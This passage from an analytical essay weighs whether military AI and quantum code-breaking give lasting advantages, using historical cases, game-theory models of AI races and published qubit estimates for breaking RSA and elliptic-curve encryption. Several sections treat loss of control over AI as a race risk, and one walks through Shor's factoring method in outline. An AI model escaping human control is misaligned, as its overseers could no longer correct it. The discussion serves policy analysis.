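Ding and Dafoe therefore dispute the idea that general-purpose technologies quickly even out military power. They argue that an army cannot electrify by buying a single dynamo. Horowitz's fast-spread scenario can still be right about the software, since a rival can download an AI model in an afternoon. Changing how a whole force repairs vehicles, moves supplies and plans operations takes much longer, and a strong civilian AI industry helps with all of it. In this version of the view, leads can last, but they go to the country with the broadest skills and industry. The argument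 hardly applies to code-breaking, which a single machine could do.

### An arms race or an adoption competition

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, thinks "arms race" is the wrong name for military competition in AI. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021) uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition of an arms race, in which competition makes rivals' military spending grow abnormally fast. Spending normally grows 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, but in an arms race it grows more than 10 per cent and sometimes as much as 25 per cent.

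AI spending fell far short of that threshold. Bloomberg Government estimated that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal 2020, about 0.7 per cent of its budget. Even doubling that sum in a year would have added less than one percentage point to the whole budget's growth. Private companies spend far more on AI, but most of that money does not go into weapons.

In an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put AI at roughly 1 per cent of the Pentagon's budget and described the rivalry with China as an "adoption competition". He said that working out how best to use a technology matters more than getting it first or having the best version.

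The spending test is less conclusive than it seems. AI is cheap compared with ships and aircraft, so a small share of the budget could still have a large effect. The American figures also don't cover China's spending, and they predate the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026. Scharre himself thinks the competition is dangerous and calls it a security dilemma.

Ding also thinks that being early matters. In 1790, Europe and India each produced about a quarter of the world's manufactured goods, and China about a third. By 1900, after Europe had industrialised, Europe's share was 62 per cent, China's was 6 per cent and India's was less than 2 per cent. Anyone who claims that leads always fade has to explain this change. Ding would answer that Europe's lead came from spreading many technologies through its economies, which is much harder to copy than any single machine.

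### No finish line

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, an article for the national security website Lawfare, the law professors Yonathan Arbel and Matthew Tokson (2026) also object to the word "race." They contrast AI with the space race, which the United States could win by putting someone on the Moon. AI has no such end point, they argue, so a country that builds a better model leads only until someone else catches up.

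They also argue that the leader's progress helps the followers. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that spends extra computing time reasoning before it answers. The company kept most of its methods secret, but competitors could see that the approach worked. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which did the same kind of reasoning. Followers can also copy a model more directly through distillation, which means training their own model on its outputs. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models for this purpose.

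DeepSeek released R1 only four months after OpenAI released o1, but the short gap doesn't show how much DeepSeek learned from OpenAI. Researchers had discussed the approach before o1, and DeepSeek may already have been working on it. Leaks of a leader's ideas also keep the gap from growing but don't necessarily close it, so a follower can stay a few months behind indefinitely.

Arbel and Tokson accept that AI able to improve itself is a possible exception, but they expect it to be limited by industrial capacity and electricity, where China may have the advantage. They also concede that some knowledge doesn't leak easily. The United States has led in stealth aircraft for decades, and the lead in extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process used to print the most advanced chips, has also lasted. Both technologies depend on factories, enormous investment and skills learned on the job.

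### Two leads that ended

HMS Dreadnought entered service with the British navy in December 1906. It carried ten heavy guns where earlier battleships usually had four, and its steam turbines made it faster than any of them. Germany's first comparable ship, SMS Nassau, entered service in October 1909. The United States was planning battleships with a similar gun arrangement before Dreadnought was finished, so rivals were not simply copying Britain.

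Britain's lead over Germany, its main rival, in fielding the new type of battleship was therefore less than three years. During that time Germany had to redesign its battleships and begin widening the Kiel Canal, which was too small for the bigger ones. But Dreadnought also made Britain's large fleet of older battleships much less valuable. Horowitz argues that this helped newer naval powers such as Germany gain on Britain after initially being behind, because they had less to replace. Britain still had more dreadnoughts than Germany when war began in 1914, because it had the money and shipyards to keep building more of them.

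The American nuclear monopoly lasted from the summer of 1945 until the Soviet test of August 1949. Its largest effect came at the start, when Japan surrendered within days of the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, although historians disagree about how much the surrender was due to the bombs and how much to the Soviet declaration of war. The monopoly then helped the United States reassure Western Europe while bringing most of its troops home.

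The American atomic monopoly did not let Washington dictate to Moscow. The Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy in 1946, backed the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and blockaded West Berlin that June. The monopoly may have discouraged Soviet forces from attacking the airlift that supplied the city, but this is hard to prove. The United States had only about 50 bombs in mid-1948. Spies had given Soviet scientists a detailed account of the American design, and the first Soviet bomb was close to a copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki.

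Being first did not stop rivals from catching up with Britain after it launched HMS Dreadnought, or with the United States after it built the atomic bomb. Dreadnought did make rivals spend money, and the bomb may have shortened the Second World War.

### Using a short lead at once

People who believe in a decisive advantage can reply that a lead doesn't have to last if the leading country acts before it ends. The United States could have threatened or attacked the Soviet Union before 1949, and some people, including for a time the philosopher Bertrand Russell, urged it to. An AI lead of a few months might be enough if it allowed a country to cripple its rival.

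Arbel and Tokson write that the only way to secure a lasting win would be to conquer the rival, destroy its ability to do AI research, or threaten it so severely that it submitted for good. They call such an unprovoked attack a catastrophe and a moral abomination, and say that officials who want it should admit it publicly.

James Fearon doubts that AI could disarm a nuclear power, and in the collection by Kreps and colleagues he argues that a stronger country would also struggle to coerce one. Before nuclear weapons, he writes, war between major powers was like a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually won. Now it is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger opponent. North Korea's economy is tiny, but the United States cannot safely invade it, and the huge US advantage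 in weapons has not made North Korea give up its own.

Fearon thinks first users can still make smaller gains. Azerbaijan's early and skilled use of drones helped it take Nagorno-Karabakh. Better AI targeting might help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan, if the United States had no time to adjust. Such losses would be serious, but they wouldn't put one country in charge of all the others.

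A short lead in AI is also hard to use. A new model might produce an excellent design for drone swarms, but the military would still need factories, drones and people trained to fight with them. A six-month lead in the laboratory could easily disappear before all that was ready. A code-breaking quantum computer would involve far less delay, because its owner could start reading stored messages as soon as the machine worked. Even temporary access can be very valuable in wartime, as it was when the Allies read German codes. The reply is therefore stronger for code-breaking than for most military AI, although reading a rival's messages doesn't disarm the rival.

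### Why some weapons are hard to copy

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (International Security, 2019), Andrea and Mauro Gilli dispute the common assumption that latecomers can catch up cheaply by copying. They argue that weapons are far harder to copy now than in Dreadnought's time because they have become so much more complex. Thousands of parts have to work together, and a small mistake in one can ruin the performance of the rest. Engineers and firms learn much of how to prevent this through experience, so a spy who steals the blueprints gets only part of the necessary knowledge.

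The Gillis compare Germany's pursuit of the British navy with China's attempt to match American stealth fighters. Germany had its own dreadnoughts within three years. China's J-20 entered service in 2017, about 12 years after the American F-22, and the Gillis judged that it still fell short despite China's extensive cyber-espionage. Horowitz agrees that stealth has been extremely hard to copy but regards it as an outlier. If the Gillis are right, stealth is an early example of how hard other complex weapons will be to copy.

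An AI model is an exception to their argument because it is a file and can be copied. The argument applies better to the weapons, sensors and communications around the model, which have to work together under attack. A rival could steal the best target-recognition model and still lack a missile that could use it.

Quantum computers look even more like the weapons the Gillis describe, and a country starting from nothing would probably need many years to copy one. But China may not need to copy an American one, because it has its own strong programme in superconducting machines.

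## The view that the race itself is the main danger

Some people think that what competitors do to win the race may matter more than who wins it. They fear that armed forces will field systems they haven't tested properly, that a country will attack because it expects to fall behind, or that someone will build an AI that nobody can control. Paul Scharre rejects the term "arms race" but also warns that competitors may cut corners on safety.

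No government wants any of this, so people who hold this view have to explain why governments would collectively risk it. Most of their explanations come from game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide.

### Why two cautious countries might both hurry

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that want to build AGI. Each chooses either a normal programme or a faster one that puts less effort into reducing risk. One country builds AGI first, and the other still gains something as the technology spreads.

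An example with invented numbers shows how two countries can get stuck in a race. Suppose coming first is worth 10 to a country and coming second is worth 4. If both take care, each has an even chance of coming first, so each has an expected value of 7. A country that hurries alone raises its chance of coming first to 80 per cent, but if either country hurries, the added danger lowers the expected value for both.

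| What the countries do | Expected result for your country if the danger costs 1 | If the danger costs 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both take care | 7 | 7 |
| Only you hurry | 7.8 | 5.8 |
| Only your rival hurries | 4.2 | 2.2 |
| Both hurry | 6 | 4 |

If the danger reduces payoffs by 1, hurrying is the better choice whatever the rival does. A country that hurries gets 7.8 instead of 7 against a careful rival, and 6 instead of 4.2 against a hurrying one. Both countries therefore hurry and get 6, although both would get 7 if both took care. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

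If the danger lowers the payoff by 3, a country no longer gains by hurrying against a careful rival, and would hurry only because it expected the rival to hurry too. This is called a trust dilemma. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than any human, would be a trust dilemma and not a prisoner's dilemma.

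In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by cheating even if it trusts the other, so an agreement needs penalties. A trust dilemma requires only that each side have good reason to believe the other is holding back, though this is hard to verify.

### How much safety a race costs

Governments can also choose how careful to be, instead of simply being careful or not. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model of that choice, and much later work starts from it. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, under these rules:

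- Each team has a capability, *c*, which is a random number between 0 and *µ*. A large *µ* means that teams can differ a lot in capability, so cutting corners seldom changes who wins.
- Each team chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- Safety slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins.
- The winner's AI works safely with probability *s*. Otherwise there is a disaster, which is equally bad for every team.
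- A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely. The number *e*, between 0 and 1, measures enmity. At *e* = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, two teams know neither their own capability nor each other's. Because they have the same information, they choose the same safety level, and each wins half the time. At equilibrium, neither team can gain by changing its safety level if the other doesn't change its own. To find that level, suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε.

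Cutting safety raises the team's chance of winning by ε/*µ*. On average, a win is worth *s* to the team and a rival's win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so winning instead of losing is worth *se*. The gain is therefore ε × *se*/*µ*. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and each of those wins now carries an extra risk of ε, so the loss is ε/2.

In equilibrium the gain equals the loss:

*se*/*µ* = 1/2, so *s* = *µ*/2*e*

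Safety can't exceed 1, so the equilibrium level is the smaller of 1 and *µ*/2*e*. This matches the paper's general formula for *n* teams, *µ*/*en*.

With *µ* = 1 and enmity *e* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the risk of disaster is 50 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.6, safety rises to about 0.83 and the risk falls to about 17 per cent. At an enmity of 0.5 or less, both teams take full precautions.

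Both teams would prefer to avoid the 50 per cent risk. If both took full precautions, each would have an expected result of 0.5, twice the 0.25 it gets in equilibrium. But if one team then cut its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning would rise from 50 to 59.5 per cent and its expected result from 0.5 to about 0.54. The other team would then have reason to cut its own safety, and the cuts would continue until both teams reached the equilibrium.

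### More rivals and more information

In the simplest case, going from two teams to five raises the risk of disaster from 50 to 80 per cent when *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1. With more teams, each is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by making a win riskier.

Armstrong and his co-authors did not expect their result on information, which is that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. They compare this case with two others. In one, each team knows only its own capability, and in the other, every team knows everyone's. Their formulas give these risks of disaster for two teams:

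| Capability spread and enmity | Teams know nothing | Each team knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| *µ* = 1, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| *µ* = 1, *e* = 0.6 | 17% | 58% | 48% |
| *µ* = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

A team that knows it is weak takes more risks, because it can't win any other way. If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the danger comes from close races. The leading team can maintain a safety level equal to its lead divided by *e*, so it takes almost no precautions if its lead is tiny.

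Adding teams isn't always harmful when each team knows only its own capability. If capability matters much more for winning than cutting corners on safety, adding teams makes it more likely that the winner is a strong team with little need to take risks.

In this model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck, so a weaker state sometimes wins. Without luck, their formula for two states that know nothing gives the same *µ*/2*e*. They find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead nearly guarantees victory.

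They also revise the finding on information. States that can see each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety drastically. In the model, the race is safer when states know everyone's capability than when each knows only its own, except when small leads are decisive. Sarah Kreps argues, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, that a more open race would be safer. By this model, she is right if luck plays a large part and wrong if the race is close and a small lead settles it.

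False beliefs about a rival can also keep a race going. Emery-Xu and his co-authors give the example of the Manhattan Project. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and urged a delay for more calculations, but the project went ahead, partly because the US government didn't know how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail.

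### Why racing might defeat its own purpose

The case for haste depends on the claim that coming second would be a catastrophe. It assumes that artificial superintelligence (ASI) would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and put their survival first. Katzke and Futerman reply that if these assumptions are true, the race is also extremely dangerous.

If both are true, a country about to lose the race has a strong reason to attack before its rival finishes. Haste also makes the winner more likely to lose control of its system. Even if the winner keeps control, whoever runs such a powerful system might escape ordinary democratic checks. Katzke and Futerman therefore name war between great powers, loss of control and damage to liberal democracy as the three main risks, so a country would endanger the survival and freedom it was racing to protect.

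Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, list slightly different dangers: losing the race, starting a war and losing control of AI. They also explain in more detail how a war could start. Nobody can count AI capability the way they count missiles, so each side may overestimate its chances of winning. Automated weapons leave leaders less time to decide. A country might also enter a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack had already compromised its systems.

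James Fearon's argument that a country could not safely use AI to disarm a prepared nuclear power weakens both this case and the case for racing equally. If no decisive advantage is available, countries have less reason to race for one or to attack a rival that seems close to getting it. Rendall and his co-authors add that a mistaken fear of a first strike could still make leaders quick to attack in a crisis. Fearon's argument doesn't affect the risk of losing control.

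Supporters of racing usually reply that China would race whatever the United States did, but game theory can't settle whether it would. Rendall and his co-authors think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and that an openly declared American race could provoke it to do so.

### When a pause would be in a country's own interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) calculate how bad a disaster would have to be before selfish states chose to pause, in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. Armstrong's model values a disaster at 0, the same as a rival's victory at the highest level of enmity, while theirs allows a far lower value.

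Two states each choose to race or pause. A state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure that the authors base loosely on surveys of AI researchers. A safe win is worth 1, a rival's safe win is worth 1 − *W*, and a catastrophe costs both states *C*. The number *W* is the winner's advantage, and σ measures how uncertain the contest is. For two evenly matched states, neither gains by breaking a mutual pause once

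*C* ≥ ½ × (*W*/0.15) × (1 − exp(−0.15/σ)) − 1

A second formula gives the higher cost at which a state would pause even if its rival kept racing. The paper's formulas give these values for evenly matched states:

| Winner's advantage and uncertainty | A mutual pause can hold if *C* is at least | A state pauses whatever its rival does if *C* is at least |
|---|---|---|
| *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
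| *W* = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| *W* = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, both states race if the harm from a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times the value of a safe win, and both pause if it is more than 8.9 times that value. Between these thresholds they face a trust dilemma, in which they may both race or both pause, depending on what each expects the other to do. A smaller prize or a more uncertain contest makes a pause easier to sustain.

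When the states are unequal, one may pause while the other races. Suppose that *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1, and that the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both paused. If the loss from a catastrophe is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses but the follower races, because racing is the follower's only real chance of winning. So a leader's pause doesn't guarantee that its rival will pause too, even if both understand the danger equally well.

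"Pause" has an unusual meaning in these equations. A state that pauses can still win, and some state always does, so the model compares reckless development with slow and perfectly safe development. A ban under which nobody builds ASI would give different results. The states also choose only once, and the model ends when the first of them succeeds. The paper acknowledges both limits.

They argue that a pause is becoming more realistic because people increasingly see uncontrolled AI as dangerous. Their evidence includes open letters, opinion polls, President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety and the international summits that began that year. But President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and leaders' views count most in this model. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned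 for a ban on superintelligence.

### Separating the prize from the shared danger

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, asks how much of the incentive to hurry comes from wanting to win and how much from sharing the danger. He models three commercial AI laboratories, not states. Each chooses what share of its computing power to use for making its AI more capable. A catastrophe at any of them wipes out the value of all three, but each takes into account only a third of the hazard it creates, which Gan calls the hazard externality.

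A laboratory slows down only if another month of delay reduces the total hazard by enough. For a racing laboratory, the required reduction is

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

where *N* is the number of laboratories, *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly an early arrival improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With Gan's numbers this comes to about 8.3 per cent a month, nearly all of it from the contest for the prize. A common rule that bound all three laboratories would accept the delay for a reduction of only 0.25 per cent.

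| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 75% |
| Each counts all the hazard it creates, but the contest remains | 3.1% | 33% |
| Speed no longer helps to win the prize, but the hazard externality remains | 0.33% | 12% |
| A common rule binds all three | 0.06% | 6% |

Racing laboratories get through the most dangerous stretch of development in 18 months, compared with 69 months under the common rule. If one laboratory adopts the slow pace alone, the others slow down only partly, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 per cent.

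These percentages depend on Gan's assumptions and are not forecasts. He takes the 75 per cent risk from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the strength of the contest so that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on research. The contest's share of the extra risk depends on which force he removes first, so he averages the two orders and gets 65 per cent. If he starts from a 25 per cent risk, that share falls to 44 per cent. The sounder finding is that the two forces multiply each other, because removing either one slows the race a great deal.

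Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. In the model, requiring every laboratory to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 per cent reduces the risk only from 75 to about 54 per cent, because the laboratories respond by racing faster.

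In this model, the race would also slow if every laboratory published its findings at once, so that none could get ahead. This would be hard to extend to rival countries, because Gan leaves out foreign competitors, who could also read the findings.

### "Mutually Assured Deregulation"

The legal scholar Gilad Abiri thinks the race does harm even if winning it brings no decisive advantage. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), he criticises the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". His examples include Senator Ted Cruz, who said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", and OpenAI, which warned of Chinese ambitions while asking for relief from state laws.

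He finds a milder version in China, whose 2023 rules on generative AI kept strict content controls but dropped a proposal to license every service, partly to help the industry grow.

Abiri argues that the sacrifice makes sense only under three assumptions, and he rejects all of them.

The first claim is that a burst of speed produces a durable lead. He replies that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months. This is a good reason not to give up permanent safeguards for a temporary lead. But it also means a country that slows down alone could fall behind in months, as supporters of deregulation fear.

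The second assumption is that regulation slows innovation. Abiri answers that clear rules reduce uncertainty and can attract investment. He cites research on environmental standards, some of which finds that they encouraged cleaner technology. This is his weakest point, because much of the evidence comes from outside AI. Good rules may also help an industry over ten years and still delay a particular system by six months.

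The third assumption is that deregulation makes a country safer overall. Abiri thinks it makes the country less safe, at first by leaving it open to cyberattacks and disinformation, later by making biological weapons easier to build, and finally by encouraging developers to release AI that nobody can control. An enemy can exploit the first two weaknesses without winning any race.

Abiri reaches a similar conclusion to Katzke and Futerman from the opposite assumption about the advantage gained by winning the race. If the advantage is decisive, competing for it is extremely dangerous, and if it disappears within months, it isn't worth giving up much safety for. But many military systems fall between these extremes. A better drone or targeting system may give a real advantage for a year or two and carry only a moderate risk, and neither argument shows that hurrying to field it would be a mistake.

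### Armed forces do not race for a single prize

Armstrong's model ends when one team builds a powerful AI. Armed forces field many systems over many years, and no single system decides the competition. This should make them more careful than the model predicts, because losing one round does less harm than losing the race in the model, which has the same effect as lowering *e*. Each side can also respond in later rounds to what the other did earlier.

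A long competition can also be more dangerous because the loser, like the winner, keeps its systems in service, so either side can cause an accident. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a race becomes more dangerous as the loser's precautions matter more compared with the winner's. Precautions slow the side that takes them, while both sides benefit.

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, suggests that dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and proliferation, could instead create conditions for cooperation. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a country that is behind also waits until it has caught up before using a risky technology, if it has limited capability or is only moderately hostile towards the leader.

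The models also assume that everyone shares the harm from a disaster. But if a drone attacks its own side or a navigation system sends an aircraft into a mountain, most of the harm falls on the force that fielded it. In the nearest case in Gan's model, each laboratory takes into account all the hazard it creates. This reduces the risk from 75 to 33 per cent, still far above the 6 per cent under a common rule. Competitors that suffer from their own failures are therefore more careful, but they are still tempted to hurry.

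The assumption that safety reduces speed is the most doubtful one for weapons. Suppose that giving up one unit of safety gains a team only *k* units of score instead of one. The derivation above then gives a safety level of *µ*/2*ek*. With *µ* = 1, *e* = 1 and *k* = ½, both teams take full precautions and the 50 per cent risk disappears. If safety work makes a system perform better, *k* is negative and skipping it doesn't help a team win.

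Much military safety work also makes weapons more effective. A target-recognition system that mistakes friendly vehicles for enemy ones is both dangerous and a bad weapon, so a force that wants to win has good reason to fix it. Thorough testing takes time, but a force that skips it may not find the faults until battle.

A military system can be effective but unsafe when the harm it causes falls on someone else or happens rarely. A targeting system that works faster but hits more civilians may still look like a success to the force using it. Software that misclassifies an exercise as an attack might do so only once in ten years, long after the officials who approved it have left, but that error could start a war that harms both sides. Armstrong's model fits these risks much better than it fits ordinary malfunctions, and it best fits a race to build the most capable general-purpose AI. Establishing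 whether armed forces are in fact weakening their tests requires evidence that no model can supply.

### What carries over to quantum computing

When a code-breaking quantum computer makes a mistake, it gives a wrong answer. If it is factoring a large number, an ordinary computer can check the result almost instantly by multiplying the factors, and the operator can run the calculation again. Building the machine faster doesn't require giving up much safety. Quantum code-breaking therefore has no equivalent of the 50 per cent risk in Armstrong's model, Gan's shared hazard, or the catastrophe that might persuade states to pause.

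The danger of war does carry over to quantum computers, because it doesn't depend on an accident. Emery-Xu and colleagues separate the risk that a technology goes wrong during development from the risk that a rival attacks to prevent a shift in power. A government that thought its rival was about to read its military messages might try to sabotage the machine, or might act in a crisis while it could still keep its plans secret. Two of the three dangers that Rendall and colleagues describe, losing the race and starting a war, also apply without any loss of control.

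Katzke and Futerman's argument applies only partly to quantum code-breaking, because it assumes a decisive military advantage, which code-breaking alone would not give. Secrecy could reduce the danger, since a rival can't attack a machine it doesn't know about, but it could also increase the danger, because a government that can't see what its rival has may fear a machine that doesn't exist, as Washington feared a German atomic bomb.

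In the quantum race, unlike in the AI models, a country can also reduce the danger by replacing its old encryption. This makes its rival's future quantum computer less valuable, and the country can do it alone, without threatening anyone or trusting its rival to hold back.

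## Would the first code-breaking quantum computer give a lasting lead?

Replacing old encryption protects a country's future messages, but not those a rival has already recorded. The first owner's lead therefore depends on how soon someone can build a working code-breaking quantum computer and how much of the world still uses breakable encryption at that point.

### How a quantum computer finds a private key

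Most secure connections combine two kinds of encryption. Two computers first use public-key encryption to agree on a secret key, even if they have never been in contact. They then protect everything they send with symmetric encryption, which uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt a message. Public-key methods also produce digital signatures, which let a computer check who wrote a message or a software update.

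Public-key encryption relies on calculations that are easy to do and very hard to undo. An RSA public key contains a number *N*, which the key's owner made by multiplying two secret primes. Anyone who can factor *N* back into those primes can work out the private key. Gidney and Ekerå (2019), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, describe how Shor's algorithm does this. The number 21 is small enough to show the steps:

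1. Choose a random number *g* that shares no factor with *N*. For 21, take 2.
2. Divide the successive powers of *g* by *N* and note the remainders. The powers of 2 leave 2, 4, 8, 16, 11 and 1, and then the same six remainders again and again. The length of this cycle is the period, *r*, which here is 6.
3. Raise *g* to the power *r*/2, which here gives 2³ = 8. Subtract 1 to get 7, and add 1 to get 9. The product of these two numbers is always a multiple of *N*, and here it is 63, or 3 × 21.
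4. Find the largest number that divides both *N* and 7, and the largest that divides both *N* and 9. These are 7 and 3, the factors of 21.

The method fails for some choices of *g*, for instance when *r* is odd. At least half of the choices work, so a few attempts are usually enough.

An ordinary computer can do all of this quickly except find the period. The standard RSA key has 2,048 bits, or 617 decimal digits, and its cycles are far too long to step through. A quantum computer holds the exponent in a superposition of all its possible values and calculates the matching remainders. The remainders repeat every *r* exponents, which gives the superposition a regular pattern. An operation called the quantum Fourier transform then makes the amplitudes interfere, so they build up at values related to the spacing of the pattern and cancel elsewhere. A measurement returns one of those values, and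 an ordinary computer works out *r* from it.

In elliptic-curve encryption, which has replaced RSA in many systems, the private key is a number *k*, and the public key is the point you get by adding a fixed point on a curve to itself *k* times. Shor's algorithm computes *k* by finding a repeating pattern in two exponents at once. Elliptic-curve keys are much shorter than RSA keys of similar strength, so a smaller quantum computer can break them.

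Symmetric encryption has no known period of this kind to exploit, so an attacker with a quantum computer would have to use Grover's search, which needs about 2⁶⁴ steps to find a 128-bit key. At one step every microsecond, that would take roughly half a million years. Sharing the work among a hundred machines would make it only ten times faster. Governments can therefore keep their symmetric encryption and use 256-bit keys for extra safety.

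Post-quantum cryptography replaces the public-key part with problems that have no known useful period either. The main new standard for agreeing on keys uses lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Breaking it means recovering a secret from equations that contain small, deliberate errors.

Nobody has proved that these problems are hard. In 2022 two researchers used an ordinary computer to break SIKE, a different post-quantum method that the US standards agency was still considering. Many systems therefore use an old and a new method together during the changeover, so an attacker must break both.

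### The falling estimates

Gidney and Ekerå estimated in 2019 that a superconducting quantum computer with 20 million physical qubits could factor a 2,048-bit RSA number in eight hours. They assumed that one operation in a thousand goes wrong, that each qubit connects only to its neighbours on a square grid, and that a round of error correction takes a microsecond. A 2012 estimate for comparable hardware was about a billion qubits.

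In *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits*, Gidney (2025) kept those assumptions and reduced the machine to a twentieth of the size. He replaced arithmetic on very large numbers with approximate arithmetic on many small remainders, which needs only about 1,400 logical qubits. He also packed idle logical qubits about three times as densely and shrank the areas that prepare special states for the most resource-intensive operations. The calculation takes about five days, which he rounds up to a week. He sees no way to cut the number of qubits by another factor of ten without better hardware.

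In March 2026, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues at Google and several other institutions published *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, on the 256-bit elliptic curve that protects Bitcoin. They estimate that a quantum computer with fewer than 500,000 superconducting qubits could break one key in 18 to 23 minutes. Half the work depends only on the curve, which its users share, so it could be done in advance, leaving 9 to 12 minutes of work once a new public key is revealed.

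The team withheld its circuits to avoid helping attackers and instead published a zero-knowledge proof, which lets outsiders check a claim about the circuits without seeing them. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026) reports that by June 2026 other researchers had published a design that needed similar resources for the main step. Withholding the design had kept it exclusive for about three months, which is evidence against expecting the first owner to stay ahead through secret algorithms.

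In a second paper that March, *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*, Cain, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose a machine that needs far fewer qubits, each a single atom held in place by laser light. Because the lasers can move any atom next to any other, the machine can use error-correcting codes that need only three or four physical qubits for each stored logical qubit. But atoms are slow, and the authors assume each round of error correction takes a millisecond, a thousand times longer than in the superconducting designs.

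The 10,000 qubits in the paper's title are about the minimum that could work. The paper's formulas imply that a machine with 9,739 qubits would take about two and a half years to break one elliptic-curve key. A machine with about 26,000 qubits could do it in 10 days, and one with 102,000 could factor an RSA-2048 number in 97 days. Both faster designs assume that the machine can do many operations in parallel, and the paper describes its estimates as preliminary.

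The lowest estimate of the qubits needed to break RSA in the following months came from Alice & Bob, a French company that makes "cat" qubits. These almost completely suppress one of the two main kinds of error, so the machine can use most of its error correction on the other. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) gives an estimate of 22,593 qubits and 3.14 days, but only if a qubit goes about 100 years without the suppressed error. If it goes an hour, the machine needs about 45,000 qubits. The best peer-reviewed measurement is 22 seconds, and the company's own preliminary results reach a few hours, according to *Quantum Computing in November 2026* (Heffernan, 2026), a roundup that also promotes a firm's post-quantum software.

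The run time determines how many keys a machine could break in a year of uninterrupted work.

| Estimate | Type of qubit | Encryption | Physical qubits | Time per key | Keys a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | Superconducting | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours | About 1,100 |
| Gidney, 2025 | Superconducting | RSA-2048 | Under 1 million | About 5 days | About 70 |
| Babbush and colleagues, 2026 | Superconducting | 256-bit elliptic curve | Under 500,000 | 18 to 23 minutes | 23,000 to 29,000 |
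| Cain and colleagues, 2026 | Neutral atom | 256-bit elliptic curve | 26,000 | 10 days | About 36 |
| Cain and colleagues, 2026 | Neutral atom | RSA-2048 | 102,000 | 97 days | About 4 |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026 | Cat | RSA-2048 | 22,593 | 3.14 days | About 116 |

A machine with fewer qubits isn't always easier to build. Babbush and colleagues point out that designs with fewer than 100,000 superconducting qubits need long-range connections that nobody has built on such chips, and that a machine with half a million simpler qubits may be more practical. The companies behind the atom and cat-qubit estimates also have a commercial interest in showing that their hardware needs the fewest qubits.

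All of these machines are far beyond existing ones. Heffernan lists two of the leading computers in service in November 2026 as Quantinuum's Helios, with 98 qubits, and IBM's Nighthawk r2, with 120. Laboratories that use atoms as qubits have reached larger numbers. Cain and colleagues cite error-corrected processing on up to 500 atoms and an array that held 6,100 atoms without computing anything. The 26,000-atom design would need about fifty times as many atoms as that error-corrected processing used, and the design with half a million superconducting qubits would need about four thousand times as many qubits as Nighthawk has. Error rates would also have to stay low as the machines grow.

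Heffernan also reports a Global Risk Institute survey of 26 experts. They put the chance of a quantum computer that can break RSA-2048 within a day at 28 to 49 per cent within ten years and 51 to 70 per cent within fifteen.

### What the first owner could read and forge

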